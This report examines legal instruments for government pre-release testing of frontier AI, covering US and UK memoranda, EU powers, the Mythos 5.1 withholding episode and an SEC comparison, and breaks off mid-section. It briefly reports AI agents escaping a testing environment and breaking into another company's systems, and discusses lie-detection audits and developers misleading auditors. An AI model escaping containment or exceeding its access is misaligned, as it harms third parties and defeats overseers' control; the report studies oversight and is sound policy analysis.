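# Legal Instruments for Government Access to Frontier AI Models Before Release

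## What government evaluators need and what makes access enforceable

Pre-deployment access is a government's ability to test an artificial intelligence model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. This report covers frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability at their time. The few companies that train them are known as labs. Governments want to learn whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a hospital's network while the lab can still hold the model back or strengthen its safeguards. In the United States and Britain, governments mostly rely on labs to grant access voluntarily. In the European Union, the European Commission has had the power to require access since August 2026.

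Access is enforceable if a lab has a legal duty to give it and an authority or a court can impose a consequence for refusal. Whether access rests on consent or on law matters mainly when the lab has a reason to refuse, such as when a rival is about to launch, when the lab has fallen out with the evaluator, or when the government of its home country (its host state) tells it to stop cooperating.

### Who tests, and for what

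The American evaluator is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It signed its agreements with the labs as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its name until autumn 2026. The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* explains that an executive order of 29 September replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, and the centre is now officially CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, focusing on risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, as NIST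 reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

ABC News, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the US centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had no permanent leader in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had begun reporting informally to the White House.

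Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests models before and after launch. Its first two years of testing mainly covered cyber security, assistance with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). AISI cannot compel a lab to hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026), so it depends on the labs' goodwill.

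The EU's AI Office, a regulator, has more than 125 staff in six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Only one of these is an AI Safety unit, so the headcount is not directly comparable with AISI's. The office enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for models that can perform many different tasks. For the most advanced models, the Act covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts advises on enforcement.

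The three remits overlap heavily on cyber attack and weapons but differ elsewhere. The differences matter legally because the purpose written into an instrument limits what an evaluator can ask for under it. An agreement confined to cyber and weapons risks gives an evaluator no legal basis for asking to test whether a model evades human control.

### What access consists of

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time.

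With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also gives partial access to the model's internals. The evaluator might see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or train the model a little further on the evaluator's own data (fine-tuning) to find out what else it can do. White-box access lets the evaluator see and alter all of the model's internal states and training signals.

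A lab can remove a model's safeguards for evaluators without giving them deeper access. Through an ordinary black-box connection, it can offer a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and it can switch off the input and output filters. Without such a version, an evaluator who meets a refusal often cannot tell whether the model is unable to help or has only been trained to refuse. The difference matters because trained refusals work only until someone finds a way around them. NIST reports that labs frequently give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed.

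The information a lab can give evaluators covers training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the lab's own test results and its safety measures. The lab can disclose a great deal or almost nothing about each. For example, it can share full reports of its test results with transcripts, or give only a yes-or-no assurance that its findings do not contradict the evaluator's.

The largest gap between what evaluators need and what they get is in time. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which labs can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They write that in three weeks or less, evaluators can usually find the obvious vulnerabilities but cannot design new tests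 or re-run failed ones. Besides causing delay, a longer window gives the lab more time to change the model, so evaluators may end up testing a different version from the one the lab releases.

They combine the three elements into access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Where it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
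| AL1 | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, written reasoning and the option to turn filters off | Mostly minimal: system prompt, topics left out of training, assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds a detailed account of the lab's test methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
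| AL3 | Adds full view of internal states and fine-tuning to the evaluator's own objective | Adds full internal reports and a breakdown of training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or a release decision that turns on the result |

The levels are a proposal and have no legal force. Charnock and colleagues map them onto the Code's standards for "appropriate" access, but they concede that the Code is open to interpretation and that they relied on public information about what labs provide. They judge that labs can already provide AL2. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model. A one-week test is too short to meet AL1. The scheme is mainly useful to drafters as a schedule to attach to a legal instrument, because a duty to give "appropriate" access with no further detail lets the lab decide what is appropriate.

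Labs have a legitimate objection to giving evaluators deeper access, because an evaluator who can see word probabilities can work out parts of a model's architecture, and one with fuller access might recover some of its parameters. Charnock and colleagues answer that a lab can reduce this risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface or on site, though this takes staff time.

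Whether an evaluator needs the deeper levels of access depends on what it wants to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated three audits, varying the auditor's access to model internals, number of queries and computing power for analysis. In an audit of whether small classifiers treated two groups differently, extra queries generally reduced error more than extra access did, which makes sense because this kind of unfairness shows in the outputs. Another audit tested how well an auditor could detect lies told by four open-weight language models, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The auditor scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internals, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Further layers added almost nothing, and even with full access the average score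 dropped to 0.67 on kinds of lies that were not in the detector's training data.

The remaining audit is the most relevant to a lab that has become reluctant to cooperate. In it, the simulated developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final predictions scored about 0.50 no matter how many queries they made, and scores improved only when auditors could see more of the model's internals. An unwilling lab might therefore be able to grant legally required black-box access and still mislead evaluators. The evidence is thin as a basis for legislation, since this audit used small classifiers with five input features and none of the audits tested for a dangerous capability. It supports asking for some access to the internals, and for enough queries and computing power to use that access, but it does not establish specific figures for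 a statute.

The terms of access can greatly limit an investigation even when no one refuses access, as one case shows. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Goyal and colleagues recount that three researchers carried out the only outside inquiry, over six days in OpenAI's offices. The three worked from seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact anything non-public from their report.

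### The right to test, the penalty and the power to stop a release

A right to test entitles an evaluator to access the model. A penalty punishes a lab for refusing the test. A power to stop a release lets the government keep the model from customers until the lab has complied or fixed the problems the test found. A statute can contain one of these without the others, even though the term "mandatory testing" can suggest all three.

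Under EU law, WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the Commission's power to obtain access to models for evaluation separately from its power to require corrective or risk-mitigation measures and its power to impose fines. Access can extend to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the ceiling for companies with turnover above €500 million.

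Enforceable access requires a right to test, a penalty for refusal and a power to stop the release. If an evaluator has a right to test but there is no penalty, a lab can break the law by refusing and lose nothing. If there is a penalty but no power to stop the release, the lab can launch and pay the fine. The maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover is about eleven days of revenue, so a lab that expects a month's delay to cost more than that has a commercial reason to accept the fine. An authority that can stop a release but has no right to test must rely on the evidence the lab chooses to supply. CAISI and AISI test by consent, so the number of tests they have completed is not a sign of legal strength, even though their access is sometimes very good.

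### What makes a promise binding

Most access today depends on promises, so it matters which ones a court will enforce. English and American courts use broadly the same criteria to decide.

An access agreement is enforceable as a contract only if the parties intend to create legal obligations. English courts presume that businesses dealing with each other intend this, but a statement that the document creates no legal obligations normally defeats the presumption. A memorandum of understanding (MoU) usually contains such a statement. However, a document titled "memorandum" can be binding if its terms are definite and its wording shows that the parties meant it to be, and the title "agreement" does not guarantee that a document is binding.

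The agreement must also involve an exchange, which lawyers call consideration. If a lab promises access and receives nothing in return, its promise is close to a promise of a gift, which common-law courts generally do not enforce unless it is made in a special form such as a deed. An evaluator can provide consideration by paying, or by promising to share its results with the lab and keep the lab's secrets.

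Enforceability also depends on whether the signatories have authority to commit their organizations. A lab's head of policy may speak for the company without having the power to commit its engineers or its launch schedule. In the United States, only an official with actual authority can bind the federal government, and a company that relies on someone without that authority bears the loss.

A promise of access can meet all these requirements and still give an evaluator little protection. The ordinary remedy for breach of contract is enough money to put the injured party in the position it would have been in if the contract had been performed. An evaluator denied a test may have wasted only some staff time and reserved computing capacity. The harm it wants to prevent would fall on the public later, and might never happen. The evaluator cannot prove that harm, because it cannot show what a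 test that never ran would have found. The parties can agree on a sum in advance, but courts on both sides of the Atlantic refuse to enforce one that is out of proportion to the interest it protects.

A court can instead order the lab to perform the contract. Judges have discretion over such orders and hesitate to make them when performance requires continuing cooperation. A model test does, because the lab's engineers must set up the connection, repair it when it fails, and supply the right version of the model. A court could conceivably also issue an urgent order to delay the launch, but the evaluator would need an arguable right under the contract, and the court would weigh the lab's losses from delay against a danger that nobody has yet measured.

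A licence or a statute avoids much of this difficulty because the duty does not come from a promise.

| Instrument | Source of the duty | Whom it reaches | Usual result of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoU | None in law; the parties state what they intend | Those who sign | Bad publicity, an end to cooperation |
| Contract | An exchange of promises | Those who sign | Damages, termination, occasionally a court order |
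| Licence condition | A permission that the lab needs | Everyone who needs the permission | Suspension or loss of the permission, often fines |
| Statutory power | Legislation | Everyone within its scope, willing or not | Whatever the legislation provides |

A regulatory licence requires a statute that forbids the activity to anyone without permission, so a government cannot create a licensing regime by agreement with the labs. It can, however, combine instruments. For example, it can leave a voluntary arrangement in place and legislate a statutory backstop, which is a compulsory regime for any company that refuses to join the arrangement or leaves it.

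### Five questions to ask of any instrument

The label on an instrument predicts its strength only roughly. These questions get at the terms that decide whether a test takes place.

1. Whom does it bind, and by what? A signature binds the company that signed, which may not be the subsidiary that trains the model or the new firm that its former staff have founded. The answer should name the legal entity and the source of its duty, whether a promise, a permission or an Act.

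2. What event triggers the duty, and does it come before release? "Release" can mean general sale, a preview for chosen customers or use inside the lab, and a duty tied to general sale may begin after a model has been at work for months. Someone must also decide which models count. Under Executive Order 14409, the voluntary American framework of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency makes that decision against a classified threshold, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes, so an outsider cannot check whether a given model should have triggered a request.

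3. What access does the lab owe, and for how long? The answer should cover depth, versions without safeguards, information and working days. The same executive order asks for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", companies that receive a model early. "Up to" sets a ceiling, and one day would satisfy it.

4. What follows refusal, and how fast? A fine that arrives two years after launch may deter a lab from refusing next time. It does nothing about the model already on sale. The speed of a remedy has to bear some relation to the time between the refusal and the launch.

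5. Who can change or end the duty? Either party can usually walk away from an MoU, a contract runs out, and a legislature can repeal its own Act. Governments outside the arrangement count too. In September 2026, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, the White House asked frontier labs to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. The labs and AISI had not quarrelled, and no better wording between the two of them would have removed the pressure from Washington.

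### A refusal ten days before launch

Suppose a lab has signed an MoU with its national evaluator and promised "appropriate" access before each major release. It plans to launch a model on the 30th. On the 20th, after a rival moves up its own launch, the lab writes that it cannot support a test now but will gladly arrange one the following month.

The lab signed the MoU, so it is bound in honour but not in law. It may also claim that the model is an update rather than a major release and so doesn't trigger the MoU, and nobody has the authority to rule on that. Even if the lab changed its mind that afternoon, ten days would leave at most eight working days for testing, less than half the 20 that the EU Code treats as appropriate. Refusing access would embarrass the lab if the evaluator made it public, but the evaluator may hesitate to do so because it wants access to the next model. The lab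 can also end the arrangement by letter.

A lab's promise of access is somewhat easier to enforce if it is in a contract. If the lab breaks the promise, the evaluator can claim its wasted costs or ask a judge for an urgent order, though the order may not arrive in time. The government is in a stronger position if the contract lets it withhold something the lab wants immediately, such as a payment.

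A licence condition gives the government more leverage. If a lab needs a licence to release models, and the licence requires a completed test, the lab risks losing its licence by launching before the test is complete. The strength of that threat depends largely on procedure. A regulator that must give 28 days' notice before suspending a licence cannot act in time to stop an imminent launch, and a court may let the lab keep operating while it appeals.

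Under a statute, the outcome depends on which powers the legislature granted. If the authority has only a right to test and a power to fine, the lab's managers will compare the likely fine with the value of launching on time, and some will launch. If the authority can stop the release, it can act before the 30th, provided that the refusal alone is sufficient grounds and it need not first prove that the model is dangerous, which is what it needed the test to find out. A rule barring release until 20 working days after the lab has handed over the model in the required form would have avoided the emergency. Under that rule, the lab would delay its own launch by refusing access in its letter of the 20th, and the evaluator would not have to secure access within ten days.

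## Access by memorandum of understanding

The American and British evaluators get unreleased models through memoranda of understanding and similar voluntary arrangements. They have done a large amount of testing this way, some of it on versions of models that the labs never sell. In September 2026, however, Anthropic launched a model that Britain's AISI had not received, and AISI had no legal power to obtain it.

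### The American agreements

The US centre signed its first agreements in August 2024, under its original name, the US AI Safety Institute. OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after public release, and to collaborate on research into risks and ways to reduce them. By the end of that year, the American and British institutes had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and had published results for both.

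The previous administration's agreements continued under Donald Trump's government, which renamed the institute CAISI in 2025. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST says these build on earlier partnerships that CAISI had renegotiated to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under "updated MOUs".

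The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. CAISI had completed 40 or more evaluations by May, and labs often supply models with reduced safeguards for them. The agreements also provide for testing in classified environments, which matters for subjects such as nuclear weapons, where a good test may contain information that most of a lab's staff are not cleared to read. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

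NIST announced the May agreements without reproducing their text, which leaves open whether they contain the usual statement that they create no legal obligations. The announcement also doesn't specify a number of days, a definition of covered models, a minimum depth of access or a consequence for refusal. The total of 40 evaluations is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests CAISI requested but did not get.

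The agreements depend on working relationships between a few people, and the American ones keep changing. The Commerce Department pushed out one CAISI director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, after four days in the spring of 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned within months. ABC News reported in November that the head of NIST was also serving as acting director, and that Congress had started asking in August why the centre no longer published its findings.

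### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second voluntary channel, limited to models that are unusually good at hacking. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, Trump had planned to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some people in the industry wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry and thought the order otherwise much the same as the draft.

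*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design the process. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development passes a classified threshold for cyber capability, making it a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access before releasing the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. This early release is meant to let organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure use the model to strengthen their defences before others can use it to attack them.

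This timetable could let the government see a model earlier than it would under an agreement tied to public launch, because the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which may come well before general sale. A drawback is that coverage depends on hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but had ordinary hacking skills would not be covered, and the government would have to rely on the CAISI agreements to test it.

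Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An agency therefore cannot cite the order as authority to delay a release. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a president can replace an executive order at any time. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a lab worried that officials might leak its secrets needs a separate agreement or some other law to protect it.

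A lab may still have commercial reasons to take part. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, an analysis by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, notes that the order contains no penalty for staying out. It warns, however, that a company that stays out may be at a disadvantage when it seeks government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or selection as a trusted partner. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, expects that if most labs join, participation could become the standard of care by which people judge the rest. Both firms are forecasting, and the pressure they describe would be much greater for a lab with large federal contracts than for one that sells mainly to consumers.

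Ropes & Gray also point out that because the threshold is classified, a developer may not know in advance whether its model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside can catch mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

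The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that an official described it as complete by its deadline, with talks on next steps under way. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not yet disclosed the document, the measures it would use in testing or the date when companies would start using the framework. Customers and competitors could not have told whether a lab was following it.

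On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA signed another voluntary document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the two-page accord calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. None of these measures commits a company to giving the government a model. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump told reporters it was morally binding. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

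### Britain's pledges and memoranda

Britain's arrangements began as public promises. In June 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to models for research. That November, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, a group of governments and leading labs agreed that governments should help test models before and after release. The agreement had no legal force and set no timetable.

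In April 2024, less than six months after the promise, Politico reported, citing people close to the matter, that OpenAI and Meta had not given AISI pre-release access to models they were about to launch. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models the previous month without a pre-release test by AISI, and its co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that such testing was very difficult to put into practice. Only Google DeepMind had come close, letting AISI test its most capable Gemini models before their full release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy a different tester in every country and regarded the American institute as Meta's main partner.

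Inexperience probably explains some of this. Nobody had yet worked out how to connect a government team to an unreleased model without exposing the lab's secrets, and the joint tests with the American institute came later the same year. Access improved without any new law, which supports the view that labs were willing once the practical problems were solved. Clegg's objection was different, because better engineering would not remove a company's preference for dealing with its own government.

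The British government has since published memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). By their terms, all three are voluntary and not legally binding. They deal largely with investment, public services and science, and AI security is one of several areas of cooperation. None specifies a number of working days or a level of access for testing a model. Because the memoranda are public, outsiders can see what the government has and has not secured, which is harder with the American agreements.

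### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. Because the model has looser safeguards than models on general sale, Anthropic limited it to approved partners in Project Glasswing, a group it had formed around the first Mythos model, Mythos Preview. AISI already had a suitable test and a baseline for comparison from its evaluation of Mythos Preview, published in April. Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it by then.

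The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI before launch, although it had given comparable American organisations access, and that British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American labs. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeated the story without independently verifying it, and noted that Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision. Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

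Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute had not received the model, according to *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) in the London newspaper City AM. He said AISI still had strong relationships with all the frontier developers and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that a Cabinet Office spokesperson also cited the Astra test and said AISI continued to work closely with partners including Anthropic.

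A possible explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House wanted American agencies to test new models before AISI did. The Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to allow this. A senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Neither outlet got a reply from the White House. Anthropic would not discuss the matter with Politico, nor would OpenAI with Bloomberg.

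The request may also have affected Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. Relying on Politico's account, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get to test them. Neither company had responded to his request for confirmation by publication.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). A day later Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI would keep its pre-release access (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). The reversal removed an obstacle, but the labs still decide for each model whether to share it.

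| Claim | Who supports it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before launch | Financial Times; AISI's director | Confirmed |
| AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | Cabinet Office; AISI's director | Confirmed |
| Comparable US organisations had early access to Mythos 5.1 | Financial Times | Reported |
| The White House asked both labs to hold new models back from AISI | Politico; an unnamed British official, to Bloomberg | Reported, with unnamed officials on both sides supporting it |
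| Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1 because of that request | Politico's reading of Anthropic's conduct | Unconfirmed |
| AISI did not get Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna before launch | Kelly, relying on Politico | Unconfirmed |
| Washington withdrew the request | Telegraph | Reported; a British minister then said publicly that access would continue |

The link between the request and Mythos 5.1 is plausible but unproven. Anthropic launched the model more than three weeks before Politico's story, but the official's description of a standing policy suggests that the request, or something like it, already existed when the model launched. Yet at around the same time, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. That would be consistent with the request if American agencies had finished with Astra early enough for OpenAI to pass it on to AISI, but nobody has said publicly that this happened.

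Politico reported in 2024 that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without a pre-release test by AISI, so reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first major model kept from the institute before launch also need qualifying. It was more likely the first such case after testing had become routine. That makes it more significant, because Anthropic could no longer say, as it could in 2024, that nobody knew how to run these tests. By 2026 AISI had been testing Anthropic's models for almost two years.

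The Next Web quoted Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, who expected more such decisions because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision a worrying precedent and said that AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. On that view, Britain was not the only loser, because the better-equipped evaluator did not get to test the model. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

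The Next Web suggested that withholding one model might be a single decision, and that the next launch would show whether it was a policy. The White House request, reported two days after the next launches, pointed to a policy. The reported reversal in October showed how easily that policy could change. Like Britain, the EU had to wait for access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, and did not have Mythos 5.1.

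### How the case for memoranda holds up

Voluntary agreements are quick to make. The US institute, now called CAISI, signed its first two within a year of the government announcing that it would be created. It had completed dozens of evaluations by the time the European Commission's power to require access took effect in August 2026. A government that had waited for a statute would have missed the chance to evaluate several generations of models before release.

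Voluntary access can also give evaluators better information than compelled access. A company facing a regulator tends to respond through lawyers, who answer only what is asked. Under a voluntary agreement, engineers can tell an evaluator where they think a model is weak and adjust the set-up during the test. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Labs have an interest in keeping this kind of help, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

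Access to models without safeguards might be hard to write into law. A legislature would have to define such models, say who may use them and provide for their security, and a company could challenge each of those provisions. CAISI gets these models by asking for them. The two sides can also rewrite an MoU when the technology changes, and NIST emphasises that it drafted the May agreements to be flexible.

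The record supports these claims only in part. How quickly testers got access depended on how ready the labs were to give it, as the gap between the Bletchley promises and routine testing shows. Testers have had deep access but little time, as in the one-week tests of Anthropic's 2025 models. One would expect this if labs give most freely what burdens them least, because providing a model without safeguards takes some engineering and security work, while a longer test may delay a launch.

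Labs' candour depends on confidentiality and good relations with government, which can discourage public criticism and limit what the public learns. The British government did not criticise Anthropic publicly over Mythos 5.1, although it may have been just as concerned not to offend Washington. What labs tell CAISI in private adds little to public knowledge now that the centre has stopped publishing.

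The ease of revising a memorandum helps whichever party has more bargaining power at the time. The Trump administration revised the 2024 agreements to match its priorities, and OpenAI and Anthropic accepted the changes. Britain had no comparable leverage over either company. Its memoranda and the White House request both expressed intentions, but the White House also had powers to back up its request, as it had shown in June by temporarily restricting exports of Anthropic's models.

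A binding duty under British law could have allowed Anthropic to tell the White House that it was legally required to give AISI the model, a much stronger answer than pointing to a memorandum. Supporters of British legislation can fairly cite the case for this reason, but much would depend on the law's wording. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so a law that required a test before release in Britain would not have applied to it. To reach such a model, the law would have to cover a company's launches abroad, for instance as a condition of selling its other models in Britain.

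## What voluntary supervision and memoranda achieved in finance

Financial regulators have relied on consent for much longer than AI evaluators have, and some of their arrangements have failed. Voluntary supervision of American investment banks ended in 2008, when the banks collapsed, found buyers or moved to another regulator. A memorandum with China gave American audit inspectors very little access until Congress threatened to bar Chinese companies from US markets. Memoranda between American supervisors and banks, and the voluntary requirements that British financial firms accept, have a firmer basis because the regulator can impose similar terms on a firm that declines.

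### Investment banks under the SEC

In early 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated the brokerage arms of the big investment banks but had no explicit authority to supervise their parent companies. Trouble elsewhere in a group could cut off the broker's funding or tempt managers to drain its capital. The SEC tried to close the gap that year with a voluntary programme called Consolidated Supervised Entities. If a parent company consented to supervision of the whole group, its brokerage arm could calculate how much capital it needed with its own mathematical models instead of the SEC's standard formula.

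The SEC's *Alternative Net Capital Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2004) required the parent to agree to report its finances and main risks, calculate the group's capital every month under the international Basel standards for banks, run a group-wide risk control system, and let the SEC examine it and its important affiliates. A broker returning to the standard formula had to give 45 days' notice, which the SEC could lengthen. The SEC could also revoke the exemption. If a broker violated the programme's rules or its capital fell below $5 billion, the SEC could restrict its business or demand a plan to raise more capital.

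Five banks without another main regulator joined the SEC's voluntary supervision program: Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), they joined for easier capital treatment and because of a European Union directive. Under the directive, American groups faced significant restrictions on their European business unless they showed that a regulator at home supervised the whole group.

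Bear Stearns had met the programme's requirements throughout when it ran out of funding in a week in March 2008, and JPMorgan bought it with help from the Federal Reserve. Early that month it held $21 billion in liquid assets, against a requirement of $5 billion. The inspector general found that SEC staff had known for years that the bank's mortgage holdings were growing past its internal limits. Staff also knew that the bank had borrowed heavily, with assets about 33 times its capital, and that its risk managers at times lacked expertise in mortgage securities, but they did not make it reduce any of these risks. An outside expert found no sign that staff had pressed the bank to raise capital before March 2008, and thought they had acted as though they had no mandate to do so while its capital ratio stayed above 10 per cent. The SEC had also admitted four of the five banks to the programme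 before finishing its inspections of them.

Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, concluded in the *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008) that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that the banks' freedom to leave at will had weakened the programme's mandate and made it less effective. When he announced on 26 September that the programme was ending, it had no independent investment banks left to supervise, because Lehman was bankrupt, Merrill had agreed to a sale, and Goldman and Morgan Stanley were becoming bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. In July, Cox had told Congress that a compulsory regime should include powers to set capital standards, examine banks and make weak ones sell off lines of business.

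Cox's explanation fits only part of the evidence. The SEC already had considerable information and some power to impose conditions, and most of the inspector general's criticisms concern staff who knew about a problem and let it continue. The same audit work also found a failure of compulsory regulation. Nearly a third of the brokers with a separate legal duty to file information about risks in their groups had not filed it, and the SEC had not enforced the duty. Staff may have been timid because the banks could leave, but the inspector general did not test that explanation and expressly made no finding on why Bear Stearns collapsed.

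The SEC division that ran the programme rejected much of the report. It complained that the expert had spent only three hours with its staff and had relied on informal notes. It also argued that the SEC had applied the international standards conservatively, and that the standards, which commercial banks also used, could not have protected a firm from a run on that scale. The inspector general replied that the division had left questions unanswered and had agreed with 20 of the 23 recommendations addressed to it.

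The comparison with AI is strongest in showing that access does not guarantee action. An evaluator can get everything it asks for and find a serious danger, yet fail to act effectively because it lacks authority or fears losing the relationship. The comparison is weaker on incentives. A bank that left the programme returned to a stricter capital formula and risked trouble in Europe, whereas a lab that ends its agreement with CAISI returns to having no federal duty to submit to testing. The SEC therefore had a stronger position than CAISI or AISI has now. Its notice period would also have helped in the example of the lab that refuses a test ten days before launch, because a 45-day notice requirement would have kept the lab bound by its duty past the launch date.

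### Audit inspections in China

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees every accounting firm that audits a company traded on US markets, wherever the firm is. This gave the PCAOB a legal right to inspect Chinese auditors, about 47 of which had registered with it by 2013. But the Chinese authorities would not let its inspectors in or let the firms hand over their papers.

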